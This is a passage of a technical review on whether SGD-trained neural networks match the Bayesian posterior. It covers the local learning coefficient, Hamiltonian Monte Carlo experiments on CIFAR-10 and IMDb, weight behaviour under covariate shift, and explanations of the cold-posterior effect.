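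A different measure asks how quickly the volume shrinks as the limit tightens. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian inference in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the weights near a minimum whose loss is within c of its lowest value. As c approaches zero, the volume of this region usually behaves like

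V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to c, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4. Making the limit 10,000 times tighter shrinks the first region 10,000-fold and the second only tenfold. A minimum with a low λ is called degenerate, meaning that the weights can move a long way in some directions with little effect on the loss. In an ordinary bowl with n weights, λ is n/2, and degenerate minima have lower values.

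To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues run Langevin dynamics near the trained weights, with a spring-like pull that keeps the samples close to them, and record how much the loss rises on average. These estimates are far from the n/2 slope that Scherlis and Belrose found for Pythia. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, report a coefficient of about 39 for TinyStories-33M, a language model of similar size, whereas n/2 would be over 16 million. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference may come from their use of KL divergence instead of the loss, or from their bell-curve prior. Whatever the cause, the two methods measure different things. *From Global to Local* (2025), which benchmarks these samplers on models of up to about 100 million weights, likewise reports that they give useful local information but are not guaranteed to sample the whole posterior.

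In Lau and colleagues' experiments with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy, even though most training losses fell to nearly zero. As with the choice of optimiser, if different settings lead to different places, at most one of them could match the posterior.

### Where SGD and the posterior part ways

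In singular learning theory, the logarithm of a region's posterior weight is approximately −nL − λ ln n plus a constant, where n is now the number of training examples and L is the region's lowest average loss. Suppose region B has a loss 0.02 lower than region A but a λ that is 1.5 higher. If the constants are equal, A has about 135 times as much posterior weight as B at 100 examples, and B has about 15,000 times as much as A at 1,000. The posterior therefore shifts from the simpler, less accurate region to the more complex, more accurate one as the number of examples grows.

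*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) looked for this switch in a network that compresses six features into two hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. Each feature has a direction in the plane, and the solutions form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five features and drops the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048 against 0.069, but a higher λ, 8.5 against 7. The formula predicts that the posterior will move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, it switched between 600 and 700.

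They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the same polygons, and λ rose as the loss fell. But SGD never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon at that amount of data. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. They chose starting points that would make the steps easy to see, so these runs don't measure how often ordinary training would reach the hexagon. The runs do show that SGD can pass through the same solutions as the posterior and stop at a different one. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis proposes only that each step SGD takes has a matching switch in the posterior, and they found no clear counterexample. The reverse doesn't hold, since the posterior switches to the hexagon and SGD did not.

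Barriers are not the only obstacle. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) used losses with only one or two weights, so the posterior can be plotted directly.

| Loss | Posterior concentrates at | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + a)²(w − a)⁴ | w = a | With a large enough learning rate, almost all runs crossed to a |
| (w + a)⁴(w − a)⁶ | w = a | Runs that began near −a stayed there |
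| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | the origin | Runs moved slowly along the line w₁ = 0 towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | the origin | Runs stopped on the line w₁ = 0 |

The last two cases have no barrier, since the loss is zero along the whole line w₁ = 0. In the third case, each batch still pushes the weights slightly off the line, where the slope leads towards the origin. In the fourth, the model is so flat around the line that every batch gives a gradient of exactly zero, so the weights stop moving. More generally, Corlouer shows that in models of this kind the batch noise near a minimum is proportional to the curvature, so it disappears in the directions that make a region degenerate. The posterior favours these regions most, but SGD can get stuck before it reaches the most degenerate point. These models have only two weights, far fewer than a neural network, and Corlouer notes that large language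 models don't usually train until they reach a minimum.

Noise of equal strength in every direction should avoid this trap. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies Langevin dynamics that starts at zero loss, in the limit where the loss dominates the noise. In the example w₁²w₂⁴, a process that starts on the line w₁ = 0, where λ is 1/2, wanders until it meets the line w₂ = 0, where λ is 1/4, and then stays there. Larsson derives a similar pull towards lower λ for a broad class of losses, but doesn't prove that the process converges to the limit described. The results don't cover noise proportional to the curvature, which Corlouer found to be sticky, or losses with sharp corners like those of ReLU networks.

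Hennick and De Baerdemacker instead try to correct for the mismatch between SGD and the posterior. They model late training as diffusion through a porous rock, in which some regions are hard to reach, and derive a long-run distribution for SGD that equals a tempered posterior, with a local temperature that depends on λ. They trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the share of SGD runs in each cluster with an approximate posterior. Before the correction, SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After it, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

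However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the scale of the correction to best fit the SGD results, so a close fit across a handful of clusters is weaker evidence than an equally close prediction made in advance. They also write that their theory explains the agreement Mingard and colleagues found, but the theory describes long-run behavior, and Mingard and colleagues stopped training early. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Hennick and De Baerdemacker limit the claim to "vanilla SGD" and to a local steady state "if it exists".

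## What did exact sampling with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo find?

Apart from guess and check on tiny tasks, the comparisons so far either approximated the posterior or examined a small part of it. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to sample the posterior over all the weights of an image classifier and a text classifier of the kind people use in practice. They compared HMC with SGD and several samplers that need less compute.

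### A particle on the posterior surface

HMC treats the weights w as the position of a particle and gives each position a potential energy:

U(w) = −log[p(data|w) × p(w)]

Probable weights lie in valleys and improbable ones on hills. The particle also has a momentum m, with one number per weight, and a kinetic energy of ½‖m‖², half the sum of the squares of those numbers. Its total energy is H = U(w) + ½‖m‖². *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the density e^(−H) is the posterior density multiplied by a bell curve for the momentum. A method that samples pairs (w, m) from this density can therefore discard m and keep posterior samples of w.

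Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum for every weight from a bell curve with variance 1.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for a time τ in short "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each of these changes the momentum by half a step down the slope, m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), moves the weights by Δ × m, and then changes the momentum by another half step using the slope at the new position.
3. Accept the new weights with probability e^(H_old − H_new), or with certainty if the energy has fallen. Otherwise, stay at the old weights and count them again.

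A frictionless particle would keep its total energy constant, so step 3 would always accept. Leapfrog steps only approximate the motion, and step 3 corrects for their error. Suppose a single weight has U = w²/2, and the particle starts at w = 1 with momentum 1, so H = 1. One leapfrog step of size 1 ends at w = 1.5 with momentum −0.25. This raises the energy to 1.156, so the acceptance probability is 86%. Two steps of size 0.5 cover the same time and raise the probability to 97%, but take twice the computation.

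HMC samples the posterior exactly only in the limit of infinitely many iterations. Early samples depend on the starting point, and a chain may take arbitrarily long to reach a region with much of the posterior probability.

### Sixty million passes through the data

Both the slope and the acceptance test use U, which is a sum over every training example. A small batch estimates the slope well enough for SGD, but its estimate of U is too noisy for the acceptance test. Suppose the change in loss between the old and new weights varies by 0.1 from picture to picture. An estimate scaled up from 80 pictures to 40,960 would typically be off by about 460, and the test takes the exponential of that estimate. Samplers that need less compute use batches and skip the acceptance test, so they sample a somewhat different distribution.

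Izmailov and colleagues used the full training set at every step. They ran their image classifier, a 20-layer residual network called ResNet-20-FRN, on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10 and, separately, from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one picture depend on the others in its batch, and used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU so that HMC would accept more moves. They also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of pictures, because it has no clear meaning in Bayes' theorem. Their text classifier, a CNN-LSTM, labelled IMDb film reviews as positive or negative.

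They chose the length τ of each simulated path by analogy with a bell-curve posterior. If its standard deviation is α, the particle swings back and forth with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its random momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. This suggests τ = πα/2. They used the prior's standard deviation for α, and later confirmed that most weights varied about as much in the posterior as in the prior. For the image classifier, with a prior variance of 1/5, τ is about 0.70. At a step size of 10⁻⁵, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, while the text classifier needed 24,836. Some experiments used up to 10⁵ steps per iteration, whereas earlier studies had generally used no more than 100.

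Larger steps would have required less computation, but the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at a step size of 10⁻⁵ to 22% at 10⁻⁴. The main CIFAR-10 experiment ran three chains of 290 iterations each and discarded the first 50 iterations of each chain as burn-in. The three chains required about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for one SGD-trained network. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 TPU devices, Google's chips for neural networks, and still needed about an hour per sample.

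### Had the chains converged?

No test can prove that a chain has converged. The standard check, R̂ ("R-hat"), compares the variance of all the chains' pooled samples with the average variance within a single chain. If one chain gives a picture a 30% chance of being a cat and another gives it 70%, and neither varies much, R̂ is far above 1. If the chains cover the same range, R̂ is close to 1. With three chains of this length, a value below 1.1 means the spread of the chains' averages is less than about 0.28 times the spread within a chain.

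R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted test probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDb. Most individual weights also had low values, but some had very high ones, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. These high values don't necessarily mean that sampling failed, because chains that differ only in how they order the hidden units would disagree about many weights and still make the same predictions.

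Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, consider weight-based checks uninformative for networks in which different weights give the same function. They also warn that checks on predictions can make samples look more uniform than they are, and they regard better checks for neural networks as an open problem. Even if the three chains agree, they may all have missed the same region, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge.

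The other checks were reassuring. The accuracy of the averaged predictions levelled off after about 50 iterations on CIFAR-10 and showed no trend on IMDb. With the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. In a flat slice through weight space, three samples from a single chain appeared to lie in separate valleys. HMC is very unlikely to jump between isolated valleys, so Izmailov and colleagues concluded that these connect through directions outside the slice. If so, the barriers that make Langevin dynamics so slow may be easier to avoid than they would be if the valleys were separate, although these chains needed tens of thousands of full-data steps per sample to move around them.

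### How close do cheaper methods come?

HMC's predictions, averaged over its samples, had better accuracy and likelihood than those of every method Izmailov and colleagues compared it with on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDb. Likelihood measures how much probability the predictions give to the correct labels. The researchers also used two measures of how similar the methods' predictions were. Agreement is the share of test pictures on which two methods choose the same label. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, averaged over pictures. If one method gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the other gives 80% and 20%, the total variation for that picture is 0.1.

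The table gives results for the image classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, a version with corruptions such as blur and noise. The HMC row again compares one chain with the other two, to measure how much results vary between chains.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
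| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 0.074 | 70.91% | 86.00% | 0.133 |
| One SGD network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 0.190 | 71.04% | 72.01% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 0.115 | 76.99% | 79.29% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.40% | 75.47% | 0.245 |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin | 89.32% | 91.54% | 0.110 | 78.80% | 77.99% | 0.214 |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.63% | 92.67% | 0.099 | 76.43% | 80.93% | 0.194 |

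Variational inference here approximates the posterior with a bell curve in which every weight varies independently. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics is the Langevin method described earlier, run with gradients from small batches. The cyclical version adds momentum and repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to help the sampler move between regions of the posterior.

On clean images, the deep ensemble came about as close to HMC as plain Langevin sampling did, and closer than variational inference. That is a good result for SGD, since the other two methods, unlike the ensemble, are meant to approximate the posterior. But the ensemble's total variation distance from HMC was still about 1.6 times the distance between HMC chains, and its predictions were more confident than HMC's. Averaging 50 networks also leaves some sampling noise, so this factor doesn't reflect only the difference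 between SGD and the posterior.

The prior could also account for some of the gap. Izmailov and colleagues gave every weight the same prior variance and tuned it on validation data, whereas ordinary training draws starting weights at a scale that depends on the layer. Accuracy changed little over a wide range of prior variances, and on IMDb, three different shapes of prior gave between 86.3% and 86.9%. But a prior that barely changes accuracy could still affect the agreement figures.

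These figures all describe averages, and single posterior samples look quite different. On some test pictures, the probability HMC samples gave the correct label varied from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a single chain. Many samples were confidently wrong, but their average was well calibrated, meaning its confidence roughly matched how often it was right. Izmailov and colleagues write that HMC samples are "individually inferior to SGD solutions" and attribute this to the samples' worse training loss.

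A bowl-shaped region shows why this happens. At T = 1, each direction that the data constrain adds ½ on average to the total loss C. With 10,000 such directions, a typical sample's loss is 5,000 above the minimum, or about 0.12 per picture on a training set of 40,960. SGD with a falling learning rate gets much closer to the minimum, so a single SGD-trained network is not a typical draw from this graded posterior, even when the average of many such networks gives predictions similar to the posterior's. Experiments with the same sampler gave little evidence that lowering the temperature improves averaged predictions on clean data.

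### Corrupted pictures reverse the ranking

CIFAR-10-C applies 16 kinds of corruption, at five intensities, to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. HMC had the highest accuracy on clean pictures but the lowest averaged over all the corruptions. Its average was 70.91%, slightly below a single SGD-trained network and about six points below the deep ensemble. Samplers that matched HMC better on corrupted pictures tended to be less accurate on them. Plain Langevin sampling agreed with HMC least of the Langevin methods and had the highest accuracy of all the methods. At the strongest level of one corruption, which makes pictures blocky, HMC scored 44% and an SGD-trained network 69%, although HMC was more than five points better on clean pictures.

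Averaging doesn't explain this, since it normally helps. To compare single networks, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on digits and added random noise to the test pictures. At a noise level of 3, one SGD-trained network classified nearly 60% of the pictures correctly, compared with around 20% for a single HMC sample. All the methods were about equally accurate on the clean test set.

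### Weights that the training data don't constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the problem to weights that have no effect on the training loss. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and use, such as added noise. Their simplest example is a pixel in the corner of a digit picture that is black, with value 0, in every training picture. A unit in the first hidden layer receives the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. The corner weight w_c is always multiplied by zero, so changing it never changes the fit to the data. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior splits into two factors:

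p(W|data) = p(other weights|data) × p(w_c)

The posterior for w_c is therefore the same as its prior, so each posterior sample contains a random value for it. Ordinary training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a bell-curve prior. The training data don't affect w_c, so the penalty shrinks it towards zero, the most probable value under the prior.

Suppose that 100 pixels are always black in training, that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and that noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to those pixels at test time. Under a posterior sample, each first-layer unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1² × 3²) = 3. In a network trained with weight decay, the 100 weights are close to zero, and so is the extra input. Averaging over many posterior samples would cancel the effect of the extra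 input on the mean prediction in a linear model, but it doesn't in a network with ReLU units.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs do not vary in some direction, even if no pixel is always black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness x, a unit receives (w₁ + w₂)x from them. The data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference, as in the two-weight model described earlier. When noise makes the pixels unequal, that random difference changes what the unit receives. For convolutional networks, the relevant inputs are the small patches that the filters scan, so shifting a picture sideways does little harm but adding noise does a lot.

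Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked this by comparing the weights along directions in which the digit pictures hardly vary. There, the HMC weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the SGD-trained network's weights were near zero. They then added noise to test pictures along either the 50 directions in which the training pictures vary most or the 50 in which they vary least. The two methods were similarly robust to noise along the directions of most variation, but only HMC was badly affected by noise along the directions of least variation.

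The next table gives test accuracy for the fully connected network on digits. Variational inference is usually less vulnerable than HMC because it treats the weights as independent. It therefore can't represent cases where the data determine the sum of two weights but leave their difference free to vary.

| Test pictures | SGD with weight decay | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
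| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightened | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Rescaled | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Striped | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

A deep ensemble is also protected, because it averages networks whose unused weights have all shrunk. As a remedy, the researchers proposed a prior with a small variance for first-layer weights in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. On noisy digits, this raised a convolutional network's HMC accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It made little difference for brightness and fog, which change the average value of the pixels. Another prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights small, helped with those.

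Small training sets have the same effect as missing variation, because a few pictures leave many directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, averaged HMC samples scored 53.4% on clean test pictures, while one SGD-trained network scored 66.4%. With 100 digits the scores were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 both were about 90%. Pakman and colleagues found a similar trend for random binary networks, although averaging should have given HMC an advantage here.

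The shrinkage comes from weight decay, which matters for the question of Bayesian sampling. Without weight decay, gradient descent leaves an unused weight at its starting value, just as it preserved the difference w₁ − w₂ in the earlier model. If the starting weights followed the prior, the unused weights of trained networks would then have the same spread as in the posterior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that SGD without weight decay was still fairly robust to corruption, because standard starting weights are small. When they drew starting weights from wider ranges, accuracy fell on most corruptions.

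The gap on corrupted pictures is therefore weak evidence about whether SGD samples the posterior defined by its own starting distribution. But it shows that ordinary training with weight decay doesn't sample the posterior under these priors, and that the difference may not appear until the inputs change. Earlier experiments counted functions on test pictures drawn from the same source as the training pictures, so they were unlikely to detect it.

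### Samplers since 2021

HMC on this scale takes too much computation for routine use, and later work has mostly aimed to reduce it. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) start with several ordinarily trained networks and run one chain from each. Their sampler moves a particle at constant speed, and the slope and small random kicks change only its direction. They drop the acceptance test because the error in the energy grows with the number of weights, so keeping the test would require smaller steps in larger networks. Without the test, the samples follow the posterior only approximately, but they argue that at a small step size this error is minor compared with the error from a bad starting point or too few samples.

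Each chain takes a fixed 60,000 steps. The method was up to ten times as fast as an ensemble that used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets the length of its paths automatically. On small pictures of clothing, a convolutional network with 61,706 weights reached 92.5% accuracy with the new method, 91.8% as a deep ensemble, and 91.9% with a single chain started from one trained network. On film reviews, the new method and the deep ensemble differed by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

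*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) extends the approach to gradients from small batches, which makes larger networks feasible. Sommer and Rügamer collect results that include an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, for which sampling reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for a deep ensemble. Researchers also sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. The sampled model detected unfamiliar inputs better than one trained with SGD, but had a slightly worse loss on English text.

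These results support the 2021 finding that averages over posterior samples predict at least as well as deep ensembles on ordinary test data, and they extend it to much larger networks. However, Sommer and Rügamer advocate sampling, and they tabulate accuracy, likelihood, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but not how closely the samples match a converged reference. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence in networks of this size with a realistic amount of compute. They also argue for running many parallel chains, whereas Izmailov and colleagues had enough compute for only three.

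Starting the chains from trained networks can also distort a comparison between SGD and the posterior. If each chain stays near its starting point and contributes the same number of samples, each region's share of the pooled samples will match its share of the SGD runs. Suppose SGD ends in region A in half of its runs, but A holds 90% of the posterior probability. Ten short chains would then typically put about half of their samples in A, even if they sampled well within each region. Izmailov and colleagues' chains started from random weights, so they didn't inherit SGD's proportions in this way.

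## Why do "cold" posteriors sometimes predict better than the exact one?

Averages over HMC samples beat SGD-trained networks on clean test data. A year earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al.) had found that SGD-trained networks did better unless the posterior's temperature was lowered. This could mean that SGD samples a sharper distribution than Bayes' theorem prescribes, depending on why the cold posterior did better. Researchers have proposed at least five reasons.

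### What lowering the temperature does

The posterior at temperature T, written with the energy U(w) from HMC, is

p_T(w|data) ∝ [p(data|w) × p(w)]^(1/T) = e^(−U(w)/T)

At T = 1 this is the exact posterior. At T = 0.1, every density is raised to the tenth power, which treats the data as if each example had appeared ten times and sharpens the prior as well. Some researchers temper only the likelihood and leave the prior alone:

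p(data|w)^(1/T) × p(w)

For a bell-curve prior the two versions are closely related, because raising the curve to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T. Cooling everything to T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 1 gives the same distribution as tempering only the likelihood to T = 0.1 with a prior variance of 0.1. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) points out that a researcher who tries many prior variances will therefore reach the same best result either way.

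Suppose two functions, A and B, both fit the data reasonably well. A's region of weight space is 100 times as large as B's, but the energy is 12 throughout A's region and 10 throughout B's. At temperature T, the odds of A against B are 100 × e^(−2/T).

| Temperature | Odds of A to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 0.034 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0000002 | about 0% |

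Cooling leaves A's advantage in volume unchanged but magnifies B's advantage in energy until it outweighs the difference in volume. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates at the weights with the lowest energy, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ordinary training with weight decay minimises the same energy divided by the number of examples, so its objective is also lowest at the MAP estimate, although training may stop at another low point.

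Cooling also narrows the spread of samples inside each region. In a bowl-shaped region, each direction that the data constrain adds T/2 to a typical sample's total loss. The 10,000 directions that added 5,000 at T = 1 in the earlier example add 50 at T = 0.01, or about 0.001 per picture. Cold samples therefore have training losses much closer to those of SGD-trained networks.

### The 2020 experiment

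Wenzel and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs and a CNN-LSTM on film reviews. Izmailov's group later adapted both designs for HMC. Every weight had a bell-curve prior with variance 1. They sampled with a version of the cyclical Langevin method described earlier, using 50-epoch cycles, and kept the network at the end of each cycle, when the simulation was most accurate. For the photographs, 1,500 epochs produced 27 networks to average.

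At T = 1 the averaged image classifier was 88.2% accurate, while a single SGD-trained network reached 92.2%. Accuracy rose markedly once T fell below 0.1, and at T = 10⁻⁴ the average still beat the SGD network. On the film reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was about 82%, and the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. The researchers tuned the SGD baseline for images separately, with its own weight decay, so it isn't quite comparable to the averaged classifier, but this doesn't affect the comparison between temperatures.

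They also found unnoticed evidence of the effect in earlier papers. Four groups that sampled neural networks had used temperatures from 1/5 to below 1/1,000, in one case because of a programming mistake. Researchers who fitted approximate posteriors had routinely given the prior's term a weight below 1, which amounts to tempering the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning had performed well at T = 1.

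### Was the sampler at fault?

If a sampler runs hotter than its nominal temperature, lowering that temperature would improve its predictions even if the exact posterior predicted very well. Wenzel and colleagues checked for this by calculating the sampler's actual temperature from its momenta, as one can calculate a gas's temperature from the speed of its molecules. If the simulation is accurate, 99% of these measurements should fall inside a 99% interval. The share was 98.9% for the image classifier and 95.4% for the text classifier, but only 67.6% and 38.4% without the cyclical steps and a separate scaling for each layer.

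They ran three further checks. On small networks with data generated from the prior itself, where T = 1 must be best on average, their sampler and HMC both did best at T = 1. On the photographs, the effect persisted when they varied the batch size, and the smallest batches gave the best predictions even though they add the most noise and so the most unwanted heat. Finally, they extrapolated to an infinitely large ensemble at T = 1, which improved the cross-entropy on the photographs from 0.358 to about 0.341, still worse than the cold posteriors.

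These checks are reassuring but, like those on HMC, not conclusive. For the text classifier, there is direct evidence of a problem. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings at T = 1 and got 85.5% accuracy, against the 81% they read from the 2020 paper. They then ran HMC on the film reviews at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and likelihood were both best at T = 1, though colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. They used one chain of 40 samples per temperature, so small differences between neighbouring temperatures are unreliable, but a gain as large as the one reported in 2020 should have been visible.

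The photographs are different, because the same sampler does well at T = 1 after one change to the training, described below. Noci and colleagues also cite work by Adlam and colleagues on Gaussian-process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula and needs no sampler. The cold-posterior effect appeared there too, whenever the model assumed the data were noisier than they were. So bad sampling can cause the effect, but it isn't the only cause.

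Cooling can bring the predictions of a poor approximation closer to those of the exact posterior. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights fairly precisely, with a posterior variance of 0.2, but leave their difference uncertain, with a variance of 20. Variational inference that treats the weights as independent gives each a variance of 0.198, so their sum has a variance of 0.396, about twice the correct value. Cooling to T = 0.5 halves this to 0.198, close to the correct value. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that, for Gaussian posteriors, a suitable cold temperature can make the approximate predictions match those of the exact posterior at T = 1. An experiment in which cooling helps an approximation like this one is therefore not evidence against the exact posterior.

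### Randomly altered pictures

The 2020 image experiment used data augmentation (random shifts and mirroring). Izmailov and colleagues reran the original sampler with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
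|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior raised accuracy by about 4 points with data augmentation and lowered it by 2 to 3.5 points without it, regardless of the type of normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation".

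Wenzel and colleagues had tried something similar and drawn the opposite conclusion. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, their best accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, while the cross-entropy was practically the same. They called this "slightly inconclusive" and relied on the text classifier, which had never used augmentation. That was weak support, given the results others got when they reran the text classifier.

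With data augmentation, the usual code averages the log probability of the correct label over the altered copies of each picture, which doesn't give a proper likelihood. Suppose a network that classifies pictures as "cat" or "dog" gives "cat" 90% on one copy and 50% on another. Averaging the logs is equivalent to taking geometric means, which are 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog". These sum to 0.89 instead of 1, and the sum varies from picture to picture. The obvious suspicion was that cooling compensated for this faulty likelihood.

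Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) tested that suspicion in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* by building augmentation into the model properly. Their network averages its probabilities over the copies, so the picture above gets 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", which sum to one. A second version averages the raw scores instead. They calculated the likelihood exactly for a small fixed set of copies and used a tight lower bound for unlimited random copies. The cold-posterior effect persisted in both settings, so the invalid likelihood can't be the whole explanation.

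They also rejected the popular idea that augmentation simply supplies more data. A person labelled only the original picture, so the labels of its copies aren't independent evidence. A picture can also be rotated by infinitely many angles, and counting each rotation as a new example would leave the prior with no influence.

Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, accept that a valid likelihood doesn't remove the effect, but still hold augmentation largely responsible. They argue that augmentation makes the model treat the labels as noisier than they are, and that tempering corrects this. The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest, since both think the likelihood misrepresents how informative the labels are. Noci and colleagues found that augmentation is sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary, so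 there may be other causes.

### Labels that are too clean

*A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) traces the misjudged labels to the way people assemble benchmark datasets. In its model, S people label each picture independently, and the picture is kept only if they all agree. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 20%, three labellers all say "cat" with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all say "dog" with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Each label in this dataset therefore carries as much evidence as three ordinary labels. For S labellers, the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power S, which is a tempered likelihood with T = 1/S.

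As the curation theory predicts, Noci and colleagues reproduced the effect by artificially curating data to different degrees, but they found no effect on a real curated dataset. Aitchison's rule also requires all labellers to agree, so real datasets that tolerate some disagreement should show a weaker effect, if any. Curation can cause the effect, but it probably didn't cause the one reported in 2020, especially since the effect on CIFAR-10 appeared with data augmentation and disappeared without it, while the curation stayed the same.

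The same idea applies more widely. Suppose the quantity to be estimated has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement gives 1. A model that assumes a noise variance of 1 gives an estimate of 0.5. If the real noise variance is 0.1, the estimate should be 0.91. Tempering the likelihood to T = 0.1 multiplies the assumed noise variance by 0.1, so the model's cold posterior is the same as the exact posterior under the real noise variance.

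Something similar holds for classifiers, with an extra step. Cubing probabilities of 80% for "cat" and 20% for "dog" gives 0.512 and 0.008, which sum to 0.52 instead of 1. Dividing by 0.52 restores a proper likelihood, with 98.5% for "cat", but leaves a factor of 0.52 to account for. Wenzel and colleagues rejected an earlier claim by Wilson and Izmailov that a simple change of likelihood accounts for cold posteriors, but the leftover factor can be moved into the prior. The factor is 1 for a network that is certain about a picture and only 0.25 for one that is split evenly between the two labels, so the revised prior favours networks that are confident on the training pictures. A cold posterior thus amounts to an exact posterior for someone who believes beforehand that the labels contain little noise, which is a sensible belief for photographs of cats and dogs.

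### A poor prior

The posterior also depends on the prior over weights. Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from their prior and ran them on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical network assigned most of the photographs to the same few classes, which is a strange assumption to make before seeing any data. The best temperature was lower for deeper or wider networks, as one would expect if the prior hurt predictions more in larger networks. However, they couldn't remove the cold-posterior effect by changing the prior's variance.

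Changing the prior's shape gave mixed results. According to Noci and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues found in 2021 that priors with heavier tails than a bell curve, which allow a few very large weights, improved fully connected networks and weakened the cold-posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy tails removed the effect but improved accuracy less. Priors that make neighbouring weights in a filter similar also improved convolutional networks, but Nabarro and colleagues report that these priors strengthened the effect in one of those networks. If a bad prior were the only cause of the effect, a better prior shouldn't strengthen it.

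Varying the size of the training set gives a cleaner test. The log-likelihood is a sum over all the examples, while the log-prior enters the energy once, so the prior counts for more when there are few examples. If a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect, the effect should therefore be stronger on small random subsets of the data. If curation is the cause, the effect should not change, because each remaining label is as clean as before. Noci and colleagues ran this experiment at six temperatures, with the same number of gradient steps for every subset size, and concluded that the results strongly link the effect to the prior.

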